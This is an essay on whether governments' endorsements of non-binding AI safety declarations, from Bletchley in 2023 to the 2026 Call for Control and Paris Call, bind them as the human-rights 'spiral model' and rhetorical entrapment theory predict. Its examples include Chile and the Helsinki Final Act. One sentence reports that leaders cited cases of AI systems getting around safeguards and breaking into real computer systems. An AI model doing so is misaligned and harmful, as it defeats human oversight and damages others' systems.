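# The spiral model and state endorsements of AI safety declarations: are the signatures tactical concessions, and have they bound anyone?

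## The question, the theory and the declarations in brief

Since November 2023, governments have endorsed several international declarations on the safety of artificial intelligence. None creates a legal obligation, but the spiral model, a theory from the study of human rights, offers a reason to take them seriously. According to the model, governments under pressure often make promises that require little of them, and critics can use those promises to push the same governments toward changes they never meant to make. Two of the declarations show why it is hard to establish from the evidence whether this has happened with AI.

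Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. They listed "appropriate human oversight" among the matters to address, saw a possible use for "common principles and codes of conduct", and resolved to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced models. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that he and the prime minister of Norway had launched. Leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed it. They wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and called on governments to develop common standards. Ten of the twenty countries had been at Bletchley, and it is not obvious why their governments had to ask again if the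 first declaration had worked.

The 2026 text demands more than the Bletchley text. Leaders wanted mandatory testing before companies release a model, access for independent evaluators, shared reporting of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create an international institution. A defender of the Bletchley text can call this progress from vague words to specific ones. A sceptic can answer that governments easily raise demands that don't commit them to anything. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the appeal is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the technical thresholds to later negotiation. Recent events may be a simpler explanation for the appeal. The leaders cited cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real computer systems, which might have produced the appeal even if nobody had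 met in 2023. The United States and China both took part in the Bletchley text but were absent from the new one at its launch.

### Why a cheap promise might matter

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink proposed the spiral model in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) to explain how international human rights rules change the way governments treat their own people, and why this happened in some countries and not in others. The model follows a government through five phases, from repression to routine respect for human rights, with tactical concessions in the middle. To relieve criticism from abroad, the government frees a few political prisoners, tolerates some demonstrations or signs a treaty. In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of a 2013 volume that revised the theory, Risse and Ropp observe that governments believe such steps to be "low cost" and are often wrong.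 The steps help domestic opponents to mobilise and give their demands more legitimacy, and the government must then choose between harsher repression and larger concessions.

The theory does not claim that a promise leads to good conduct by itself. Risse and Ropp deny that the 1999 book made that claim about treaties, and they concede that it did not fully specify the conditions under which governments move from words to deeds. Counting signatures on AI declarations therefore settles very little. The more important questions are whether anyone can use the signatures, and whether a government then does something it would otherwise have avoided.

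### The basic terms

An international norm is a shared standard for how states or other actors ought to behave. Some norms, such as the ban on torture, are also law, and others are not. The idea that governments should have dangerous AI models tested before release is at most an emerging norm.

In this literature, socialization means the process by which a state comes to accept and follow the norms of a wider community of states. Risse and Ropp distinguish instrumental adaptation, in which a government adjusts because doing so serves its interests; argumentation, in which debate changes what officials accept as valid; and habitualization, in which officials follow the norm routinely. A single government can pass through all three, and a promise it first made purely out of calculation may later become a subject of argument.

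The pressure comes largely from a transnational advocacy network, a group of activists, researchers, lawyers, journalists and sometimes officials in several countries who share a cause and exchange information about it. In the human rights cases, the network received reports from people inside the country, publicly accused the regime, and mobilised international organisations and liberal states against it. The network needs facts about violations to do this. Risse and Ropp found that during the repression phase, the lack of information made it very hard to confront a regime with anything it would have to deny.

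The revised theory tries to explain how actors move from commitment to compliance. Risse and Ropp define commitment as an actor's acceptance of human rights as valid and binding for itself. From a state they usually expect a signed or ratified treaty, but from a company or a rebel group they accept a statement that it intends to treat at least a voluntary code as obligatory. A government that endorses an AI declaration roughly meets the standard for a company but falls short of the usual one for a state. For AI, commitment therefore has to be defined more loosely, as accepting a rule in words or in law. Compliance is sustained behaviour that conforms to the rule. It requires a rule definite enough to break, and it is hard to show that a government has broken a promise to cooperate "as appropriate".

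At Bletchley, the governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and they also included narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is nowhere near it now, so a promise about frontier AI covers systems that its signatories had never seen.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first, to build the state's own capacity for testing and research. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, summarised its functions as evaluating advanced systems, driving basic safety research and sharing information with others at home and abroad. Several countries have founded similar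 bodies, and some have since dropped the word "safety" from the name. Because governments built and paid for these institutes, they are better candidates for compliance than another declaration would be. But their existence does not show that the declaration caused them. Britain launched its institute around the time of the summit that produced the Bletchley text, so it had hardly had time to feel bound by it.

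### What each kind of text lets a critic say

The summit declarations and the appeals of 2026 are not treaties, which are written agreements by which states bind themselves under international law. Governments commonly sign a treaty first and ratify it later, and until they ratify it they have little obligation beyond not defeating its purpose. Once a government is a party, a critic can accuse it of breaking the law. Other parties can demand that it stop, and can take it to an international court if the states concerned have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Council of Europe did open a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024.

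The AI safety declarations are political texts, which governments endorse in public without creating legal obligations. A text's title alone does not settle whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain and their Saudi counterpart were a binding agreement, because the wording and circumstances showed that the states had undertaken obligations. Drafters who want to avoid that result choose softer verbs, and in the Bletchley Declaration governments mostly "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage". The declaration also has no clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. Even "signature" is a loose term here, because the text ends with a list of the countries "represented", and New Zealand, which was not on that list, joined in October 2024.

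So a critic can accuse a government that ignores a political declaration of breaking its word, but not of breaking the law. That accusation can still hurt, above all when the text carries a politician's own name, as the September 2026 appeal does. A prime minister who is named cannot easily blame a diplomat for agreeing to it. The critic cannot make the same accusation against a government that never endorsed the declaration.

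The United Nations General Assembly can make recommendations, but it cannot issue binding orders except on internal matters such as the UN budget. It adopts many resolutions by consensus, which means that no member asks for a vote, and it adopted its first resolution devoted to AI this way in March 2024. A critic can then tell any member state that it let the text through, including states that would never have signed a summit declaration. But letting a text through commits a government only weakly, since it may have stayed silent only to avoid standing alone, and it may have read out a statement distancing itself from particular paragraphs.

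When the Assembly takes a recorded vote, critics know where each government stood. They can quote a "yes" back to the government that cast it. Voting "no" protects a government from the charge of inconsistency but exposes it to the charge of isolation. The count also matters to those who hope a resolution will become law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can be evidence of what states regard as law. But it declined to find a ban on using the weapons in the Assembly's resolutions against them, in part because many states had voted against several of those resolutions or abstained.

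### The declarations, and two texts from Paris

The summit texts are the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the Paris Statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The other texts are the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and two more from 2026, the Call for Control of September and the Paris Call of November.

The two Paris texts are easy to confuse. The first, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), came out of the AI Action Summit that France and India co-chaired on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The second, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is dated 9 November 2026 and was signed by both governments and companies. The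 Dutch government published this second text on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and its list of nine government signatories includes Britain, which had refused to sign the 2025 text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, without Britain, and includes a note that the text remained open to new endorsements. Late additions may explain the difference, although the Dutch list gives 9 November as the date for all nine.

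The November text credits several earlier efforts as groundwork, including the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul and the Call for Control. It does not mention Bletchley, and neither did the leaders who endorsed the Call for Control. These omissions are weak evidence that the 2023 Bletchley declaration did not strongly influence governments. Governments it had influenced might have quoted it in 2026, but half of the countries behind the September appeal had not been at Bletchley and had no reason to invoke it.

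### Three possible answers

The signatures may be tactical concessions that will bind governments later. A tactical concession is an easy step, often only verbal, that a government takes to relieve pressure without accepting the norm behind it. If so, the weak language of Bletchley gave critics something to cite, the firmer language of 2026 gave them something better, and governments will find it harder to refuse testing rules or incident reports when critics quote their own words to them. Risse and Ropp describe changes that spread over three decades, from the 1960s to the 1990s, so an absence of results after only three years, by late 2026, would not refute this answer. But its supporters must say what result they expect, because otherwise no amount of inaction could count against it.

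The declarations may be empty promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the November text has no real force, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch had been harsher about the September appeal. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the European Union and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing laws, including those against computer intrusion. If he is right, the declarations are not only empty but harmful, because they take time and attention away from enforcement.

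The signatures may also be something that the spiral model does not describe. The model begins with a government that violates a norm and denies it. Finland and Norway were not answering an accusation when they launched their appeal, and much of the conduct they want to change is by companies, most of them in the United States and China. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. Risse and Ropp admit that the original theory did not examine compliance by powerful states, and they name these two as the examples. Under the model, the research organisation LawZero and the advocacy group SaferAI would be accusers, but on the Canadian list they appear beside the governments and companies they might have to accuse. The revised theory can explain some of this, since it treats companies as actors that make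 their own commitments. It has more trouble explaining a government whose signature is mainly a demand on others. Such a government has conceded little, though a critic at home could still ask why it does not require its own companies to do the testing it wants from all companies.

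## How the spiral model works, phase by phase

When the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the delegates noted that it was a statement of principles, not a legally binding treaty. Fifty years later, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, the opening chapter of the 1999 book, Risse and Sikkink asked whether those principles had changed how states treat their citizens. The spiral model grew out of that question. The precedent is only partly encouraging for the AI declarations, because two general treaties built on the 1948 text came into force in 1976. For much of the period the book covers, critics could therefore often appeal to law as well as to the Declaration.

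Risse and Sikkink also chose norms that governments had already accepted more widely than others. Most of the book concerns the prohibitions on state killings and disappearances, torture, and arbitrary arrest. They reasoned that if there was no progress on these, nobody should expect it on more disputed rights. Their choice of countries was a harder test, because alongside well-known successes such as Chile, South Africa and Poland, they included Guatemala, Kenya, Tunisia and other places where change looked unlikely.

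### Bargaining, argument and habit

Risse and Sikkink start by asking why an army officer who has ordered killings would stop. He may have come to believe that the killings are wrong, or he may fear a trial. His superiors may want to regain military aid that another country has cut, or they may care what foreign leaders think of them. Risse and Sikkink admit that researchers often cannot tell which of these reasons applied, but researchers can document whether the killings stopped, trace what happened beforehand, and compare the rival explanations with that record.

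The possible reasons correspond to the three processes of socialization. The first, bargaining and instrumental adaptation, leaves leaders' beliefs unchanged. The second, argument and persuasion, can lead some officials to accept the critics' reasons. In the third, institutions and habit take over, and an officer follows the norm without weighing the advantages each time. Bargaining usually dominates at first, argument becomes more important later, and habit completes the change. The processes overlap, and a government can argue sincerely about one right while still bargaining over another.

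### Repression and denial

In the repression phase, a government uses violence or intimidation against its opponents and controls what the outside world learns about it. Risse and Ropp include both near-genocidal violence in Guatemala and a much milder form of authoritarian rule in Tunisia. Domestic critics are too weak to threaten the regime, and foreign critics know too little to accuse it. None of the three processes works well under these conditions, and the phase can last a long time.

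A case moves to the next phase when information gets out. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink had earlier described this as a boomerang effect. Groups that cannot influence their own government turn to allies abroad, who put pressure on it. Relatives of a missing prisoner might take their evidence to a church, the church might pass it to Amnesty International, and Amnesty might persuade a foreign parliament to hold a hearing. If the regime destroys the groups that collect the evidence, the case goes no further.

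Once the accusations are public, the government usually enters the denial phase. Officials may dispute the facts, but they also reject the idea that international human rights norms apply to them and call the criticism interference in their internal affairs. Domestic opposition is still weak, so foreign organisations and sympathetic democracies apply most of the pressure. Risse and Ropp nevertheless regard denial as critically important, because a government that answers its critics at all has begun a conversation in which it may later become more involved.

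That view seems to overrate denial, which can also help a regime. A ruler who presents criticism as a foreign attack can rally nationalist support and portray the domestic opposition as agents of another country. Whether he eventually makes concessions depends largely on whether the critics can keep up the pressure and whether he needs anything from the states that support them. Bargaining therefore still dominates this phase, even though the two sides have started to argue.

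Risse and Sikkink argue that the transnational network must do three things to produce lasting change. It must put the offending state on the international agenda, which also reminds liberal governments of the values they claim to promote. It must give domestic opponents legitimacy and some protection from violence. And it must sustain pressure from abroad and from within the country at the same time. On their account, foreign criticism alone is unlikely to produce lasting change.

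### Tactical concessions

Governments usually make tactical concessions by releasing prisoners, permitting demonstrations or signing treaties, but they can also do so by founding an institution. In 1974 Idi Amin appointed a commission to investigate disappearances under his rule in Uganda. The commission was fairly independent at first, but the state later brought it under control, and the killings continued.

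A step is tactical when a government takes it to relieve pressure without accepting the norm, and outsiders cannot observe that motive directly. A government that signs a treaty to quiet its critics performs the same act as one that signs because it agrees. Observers can only infer the difference from other conduct, such as whether the government changes its laws or tells its own police the same thing it tells foreign diplomats. Likewise, an AI declaration or a new AI safety institute does not by itself show why a government wanted it.

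A government can misjudge the consequences of its own concession because the direct ones, such as the release of a dozen prisoners or a day of marches, are easier to predict than what other people will do next. A released prisoner can testify abroad or rebuild an organisation. People who attend a permitted march discover how many others share their views. A signed treaty gives lawyers an official text to cite, so a demand that sounded subversive a year earlier now matches something the government has said. Rulers may also overrate their own popularity and assume that they can control any opening.

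Risse and Ropp call part of the result the "normative empowerment" of domestic groups, which can now present their demands as claims to rights the country has already recognised. New organisations appear, their links with the foreign network improve, and foreign attention makes it riskier for the regime to harm their members. Human rights become an ordinary subject of domestic politics. Activity shifts from foreign campaigners to people inside the country, who have more at stake and are less likely to turn to another cause.

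The government's first concession was supposed to prevent stronger opposition, but its opponents are now better organised and ask for more. Agreeing strengthens them again, while refusing may mean using force in front of an audience that did not exist a few years earlier. Risse and Ropp therefore call the phase precarious. Repression can take the country back towards the start of the spiral, though the foreign network may survive and resume its work. Further concessions can lead to a change of policy or regime.

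Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, report that in the authoritarian cases improvement almost always followed regime change and democratisation, with Morocco as the one exception. This qualifies the common picture of a ruler who talks himself into better behaviour, because concessions more often helped other people replace him and make the changes he would not. Advocates of AI safety cannot rely on regime change in the stable democracies among the signatories, although an election can remove the politicians who signed.

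Both liberalization and a crackdown fit the model's prediction, so neither outcome tests it severely. A government that made concessions, faced little new mobilisation and stayed in the same phase for decades would count more against it. China comes close. *Human rights, transnational actors and the Chinese government* follows the country from the campaign against "rightists" in 1957 to the end of 2003. It concludes that the model validly explains many changes in the government's practices and in its replies to critics, but it places China only in the third phase by the end of that period. A decade later Risse and Ropp still wrote of China's "continuing resistance" to human rights pressure. A supporter of the model can reply that the process is slow in a powerful state, but that reply also needs a time limit to be testable.

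Bargaining dominates at the start of this phase, because the government is making concessions to relieve pressure. By the end, argument matters more, because officials must explain why they are ignoring a norm they previously accepted. The theory of rhetorical entrapment concerns how much the embarrassment of this inconsistency can force them to do.

### From accepted rule to routine conduct

Prescriptive status begins when a government treats the norm as valid. It ratifies the relevant treaties and their optional protocols, some of which allow individuals to complain to an international body. It changes domestic law, creates institutions such as a human rights commission, and refers to the norm regularly in its administrative work. Risse and Ropp look for these steps in combination, since signing a treaty can also be a tactical concession.

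Violations can continue throughout this phase, but the government and its critics now argue about whether the government has broken a rule that both accept. Critics can now use courts and complaint procedures as well as publicity. Argument is the main process, while institutionalization becomes stronger. A case stalls here when the laws are good but the police ignore them. Compliance researchers would say that the state has produced the output (laws and institutions) but not the outcome (better conduct).

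The outcome is rule-consistent behaviour, in which the state follows the norm routinely, mainly out of habit, and the network can reduce its campaigning. Risse and Ropp explain how a country gets this far by describing a contest on two levels, in which domestic supporters of the norm use international help to defeat domestic opponents of putting it into practice. Risse and Sikkink add that lasting improvement requires the rule of law, because otherwise good conduct depends on whoever is in power.

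Even routine compliance can break down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government endorsed interrogation methods such as waterboarding, and Risse and Börzel observe that the effort to weaken the ban on torture came from the top of the government, not from the military as such. The 1999 model could not easily explain this because it assumed a core of liberal states that followed the norms and could legitimately teach them to others.

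### Chile from 1973 to 1998

Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink wrote the 1999 book's chapter on Chile and Guatemala. Chile is a useful case to follow because the dates are well known, although where one phase ends and the next begins is a matter of judgment.

The armed forces under General Augusto Pinochet seized power on 11 September 1973 and began to imprison, torture and kill supporters of the elected government. More than half of the deaths and disappearances later documented by an official commission occurred that year. But the regime never achieved the isolation that the repression phase requires. In October 1973 several churches founded a committee to help prisoners and their families, and organisations abroad soon got the evidence they needed from its records.

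Denial followed quickly. In early 1975 the UN Commission on Human Rights set up a working group on Chile. The government agreed to let the group visit, then withdrew its permission in July. Pinochet forced the churches to close their committee at the end of that year. In January 1976 the Catholic archbishop of Santiago replaced it with the Vicariate of Solidarity, which the regime could not close so easily because it was an office of the Church. The Vicariate continued to collect testimony and file court petitions. Judges rejected most of the petitions, but even those left a written record.

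Pressure on the regime grew in 1976. The United States Congress cut off military aid and arms sales, and in September agents of Chile's secret police killed Orlando Letelier, a former minister, with a car bomb in Washington. The government soon began making concessions. It released about 300 prisoners in November 1976, dissolved the secret police in August 1977, ended the state of siege in March 1978 and admitted the UN working group that July. The first two steps show that a concession can bring little real change. Most of the political prisoners' cases had never come to trial, and a new agency took over the work of the secret police and continued to torture people.

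Pinochet resisted during the same period. In January 1978, after the General Assembly condemned Chile again, he held a vote in which Chileans could support him against "international aggression", and the government announced a large majority in his favour. In April he decreed an amnesty that covered most crimes committed since the coup. So the concessions did not move Chile steadily towards compliance, and for several years they probably helped stabilise the regime.

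Mass protests began in May 1983. The government responded with talks, then with troops, and in November 1984 it imposed a new state of siege. This resembles the choice between liberalization and repression that the model predicts, except that the government tried both. The protests also had an economic cause, since the economy had collapsed in 1982 and many protesters had lost their jobs. It is also unclear how much the model explains the regime's defeat on 5 October 1988, when about 56 percent of voters refused Pinochet another eight years in office, because the regime's own 1980 constitution had scheduled that vote. The model helps more to explain why Pinochet could not ignore the result, since by then the opposition could organise, count votes independently and call on foreign observers.

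Chile's prescriptive status phase overlapped with the end of the dictatorship. Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture on 30 September 1988, five days before the vote, while Pinochet was still in power. Taken alone, that ratification looks tactical, but later changes made it more significant. A 1989 constitutional reform obliged state bodies to respect treaty rights. In 1990, an elected president took office in March, Chile set up a truth commission, and it accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in August.

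Conduct changed faster than accountability. The state no longer made opponents disappear, but judges continued to apply the 1978 amnesty for much of the 1990s, and Pinochet commanded the army until March 1998. That October, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request. Risse and Sikkink, who were finishing the book, list the arrest among the events that surprised them. Chile is therefore a success for the model, but the government that made the concessions had to lose power first, and an economic crisis and a constitutional timetable also contributed.

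### What the 2013 volume changed

By 2013 every state had ratified at least one human rights treaty, so a signature was a poor way to tell governments apart. Risse and Ropp concluded that explaining commitment was no longer very interesting, and they turned to compliance. They placed the later phases on a single line from tactical concessions, where commitment begins, through prescriptive status to rule-consistent behaviour.

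The revised theory includes four mechanisms that can move an actor along this line. Risse and Börzel, who summarise the volume, begin with coercion, which leaves the actor almost no choice, as when a court enforces a law or, in the extreme case, foreign troops intervene. Incentives leave the decision with the actor but use sanctions or rewards to change what it stands to gain or lose. Risse and Börzel consider incentives more important than coercion in the overall process.

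They give persuasion a smaller role than readers of the 1999 book might expect. Governments very rarely change course because of the better argument alone, and outsiders usually combine arguments with incentives. Public shaming also belongs under this heading, but it works only if the accused government, or an audience that matters to it, believes in the norm. Nobody can shame a minister for allowing the release of an untested AI model if neither he nor his voters think testing is a duty.

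The original spiral model did not include capacity-building. *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) assumed that governments which broke the rules were unwilling to follow them, but some were unable. A ministry may sincerely oppose police torture but have no control over remote police stations. Sanctions and speeches then accomplish little, while training and administrative reform might help. Similarly, a government that has promised to evaluate advanced AI models cannot do so without skilled staff and access to the models.

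The volume also added scope conditions, which concern a state's regime type, its administrative reach, how centrally it can implement a rule, and its material and social vulnerability. Risse and Ropp report that critics had found a "linear teleological bent" in the first model, which seemed to imply that every country would eventually reach the final phase. The scope conditions partly answer this criticism because they let the theory try to explain why a country stops halfway.

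The revised model still assumes that its mechanisms are broadly complementary, so that sanctions, arguments and training all push in the same direction. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, a chapter of the same volume, consider this empirically doubtful because one form of influence can crowd out another. If foreign donors pay a government to respect a norm, for instance, its officials may come to see respect as a service they can withdraw when the money stops. The order in which outsiders apply the mechanisms may matter too. Goodman and Jinks accept that the 1999 book mentioned backlash, but they regard backlash as only the most obvious way pressure can fail. Some of the effects that concern them involve no calculation, and the officials under pressure may not notice them.

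## How a government can be trapped by its own words

In rhetorical entrapment, a government keeps a promise it would still rather ignore because it can't find an excuse that would satisfy the people whose opinion it cares about. This part of the spiral model matters most for non-binding texts because it requires neither a court nor sanctions.

The process begins when a government publicly supports a standard. An audience that matters to the government, such as voters, a parliament or allied leaders, must remember the claim or care when someone brings it up. A critic then quotes the claim when the government is not following the standard. The government has to reply, and it cannot easily call the standard worthless without admitting that it never meant what it said. So it argues within the terms it has already accepted, and if it runs out of good arguments, it makes a concession. The process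 can fail at any step. For example, the critic may have no platform, or the government may have an excuse that its audience accepts.

### The European Union's promise to the East

*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) uses rhetorical entrapment to explain why the European Union moved to admit the former communist countries. In March 1998 the Union began the accession process with ten of them and detailed negotiations with five. Most member states had little to gain from this. In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland feared losing subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants also lacked the bargaining power to force enlargement. Trade with the Union made up roughly 40 to 65 percent of total trade for most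 of them, but trade with them made up no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade. The members had already offered association agreements, which gave the applicants trade without membership, and could have stopped there if they had considered only their own interests.

But the member states had been making promises for decades. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community allowed any European state to apply, and Western leaders regularly said they regretted the division of the continent. These statements required no action during the Cold War, when no communist country could have joined. In December 1989 the leaders of the member states again said they aimed to overcome Europe's divisions, and the new governments in the East treated this as a promise of membership, although the leaders had not explicitly made one. The new governments also had allies inside the Community.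 In August 1991 Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained about politicians who made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

France is one example of how this pressure worked. According to the memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President François Mitterrand, Mitterrand felt that resisting the Community's enlargement put him in a morally awkward position. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland supporting their hopes of joining. It continued to block an official commitment by the Community, but the Hungarian prime minister could now announce that he trusted Mitterrand's word. In June 1993 the member states accepted enlargement as a common goal, with hardly any discussion.

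Schimmelfennig believes that the reluctant governments stopped objecting in public without changing their minds, an effect he calls "silencing". They pursued their interests elsewhere, by bargaining hard over minor trade concessions and budget reform. He admits that he has no direct evidence of their motives. Much of his evidence is the absence of objections, which is weak support for the argument, since governments may also have kept quiet because the commitment was vague and the costs were years away. Schimmelfennig accepts that this made agreement easier, but replies that each small commitment made the next refusal more embarrassing, so a government that had agreed to the goal could not easily oppose the preparations for it.

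### Whether anyone must be persuaded

Schimmelfennig still assumes that governments partly share the values of a community. A sincere member may feel ashamed when someone exposes its inconsistency, and a cynical one will worry about its standing, even though the shared values do not determine what either wants in a particular dispute. The trap should therefore work poorly on a government that does not see itself as a member of the community.

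Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, try to do without this assumption. They consider persuasion a problematic explanation, both theoretically and methodologically, and treat rhetoric as a form of coercion instead. Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public whose support both sides want. The claimant offers a frame, meaning an account of what the dispute is about, and draws a policy conclusion from it. The opponent can accept both, accept the frame but dispute the conclusion, or reject the frame. The opponent's options depend on which arguments the public already regards as legitimate. When he has no acceptable rebuttal left, he must give way, whatever he privately believes.

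The main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel whose men have been conscripted since 1956. Druze leaders argued that citizens who had the same duties as Jewish Israelis deserved the same rights. Israeli officials had praised military service as the mark of a good citizen, so they found this argument harder to dismiss than similar demands from Arab citizens who did not serve. The Druze won concessions, though not full equality.

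Neither theory requires the critic to persuade the government. For Schimmelfennig, the government must identify to some extent with the community whose standard it is breaking, while for Krebs and Jackson it only needs to face an audience it cannot safely ignore. The second view makes entrapment between rival powers easier to imagine, but it still requires the public to believe in the standard already, as shaming does.

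Such audiences may also be getting harder to find. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) found strong support for Schimmelfennig's theory in a set of short essays on recent enlargement. But they warned that the theory's limits need closer attention now that these issues have become more politicised and populist parties compete with liberal ones.

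### The Helsinki Final Act

The closest historical parallel to the AI declarations is the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975. The leaders of 35 states signed it, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other country in Europe. They did not want a treaty, so they wrote into the text that it could not be registered as one with the United Nations. It still contained ten principles for relations between the signatories, and promises on security, trade and contact between people. The signatories also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

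The Soviet Union had been asking for a European security conference since 1954. It wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War, and it got a principle declaring frontiers inviolable, although the text still allowed states to change them peacefully and by agreement. Moscow also hoped for trade and technology. In return, Western governments insisted on a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. This made some Soviet leaders uneasy. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Another of the ten principles, which ruled out intervention in internal affairs, seemed to support him. The signature resembled a tactical concession, but the Soviet government signed less to relieve pressure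 than to gain something it wanted.

Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to monitor compliance. They collected complaints from prisoners' relatives, religious believers and people who could not get permission to emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed similar groups within a year. In January 1977 the founders of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia quoted the Final Act and the two UN human rights covenants to their government. The government had ratified the covenants, so their appeal did not depend on a non-binding text alone. In the United States, Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance after Representative Millicent Fenwick met Soviet dissidents.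 In 1978 American activists founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch.

The Soviet authorities responded by imprisoning the monitors. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and in May 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. In September 1982 the last three active members of the Moscow group dissolved it. For most of the first decade, the people who quoted the Soviet government's words suffered much more because of them than the government did.

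The review meetings kept human rights under discussion abroad. At Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg raised the cases of individual dissidents, which made some of his allies uncomfortable. The closing document did not mention human rights. At Madrid, from 1980 to 1983, more delegations were willing to name victims, and the participants agreed on new language about religious freedom and trade unions. The Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments made their agreement conditional on better Soviet conduct. By the time the meeting closed in January 1989, the Soviet Union had released hundreds of political prisoners, let more people emigrate and stopped jamming Western radio stations.

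These were politically difficult steps in the direction that critics had demanded, but historians disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to them, or to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe later that year. Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), argued that the Final Act mattered a great deal because it gave scattered opponents a common language and a legitimate demand, and helped them push Western governments to take human rights more seriously. The American government had cared little about these provisions in 1975, so on this account the activists put pressure on Washington before they could influence Moscow. Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), put more weight on the network of activists, diplomats and politicians who used the text, and traced their influence on Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

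Sceptics see other causes. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline forced the Soviet leadership to retreat. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin pointed out that organised opposition was tiny in most of the bloc outside Poland. He attributed the collapse mainly to failing, indebted regimes and to Gorbachev's decision not to rescue them. Even in Poland, the strikes that produced the Solidarity trade union in 1980 began after a rise in meat prices.

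The sceptics better explain why the Soviet Union needed good relations with the West and why the regimes fell so quickly. They are less convincing about why Gorbachev's government offered prisoner releases and emigration as well as arms cuts. The activists and the review meetings help explain that choice, because they had made progress on those issues one of the conditions for better relations. This does not show that the Final Act brought down communism, and even this more limited influence required a new leader, a weak economy and more than ten years of pressure. It also helped that the text already provided for a follow-up meeting and that critics could document violations by naming a prisoner.

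### Do voters mind a broken pledge?

At Helsinki the audience was mainly foreign governments and activists. In a democracy, voters could play the same role if they disliked seeing their government break its word. The historical record makes it hard to tell whether voters mind, because governments usually join agreements that they or their voters already like. Researchers have therefore run survey experiments in which they randomly choose who reads that the government has made a promise.

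In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) did this with the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and face no formal penalty for missing them. In November and December 2018 they surveyed 2,230 American adults, recruited to resemble the population in gender, age, ethnicity and region. Everyone read about an imagined future in which the United States either joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years, or refused to join. Participants then chose between pairs of policies. A 25 percent cut would add $32 a month to the average household's energy costs, a 10 percent cut would add $10, and doing nothing would leave them unchanged. A further experiment with 1,248 people changed the size of the pledge to 10 or 30 percent. The table gives the percentage who preferred the more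 ambitious policy in each pair.

| Choice | No pledge | 10% pledge | 25% pledge | 30% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut over no action | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| 25% cut over 10% cut | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| 10% cut over no action | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The 25 percent pledge raised support for a matching cut by 14 points when the alternative was inaction, and by 29 points when the alternative was a cheaper, smaller cut. Among Republicans, who liked the policy least, it raised support by 19 points when the alternative was inaction. The pledge had almost no effect on the choice between a 10 percent cut and inaction, probably because both would have broken it. In another experiment, with 1,574 people, Tingley and Tomz varied the monthly cost of the larger cut. At $64, the pledge still raised support for the larger cut over the smaller one from 27 to 63 percent, but at $128 most people rejected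 the larger cut with or without a pledge.

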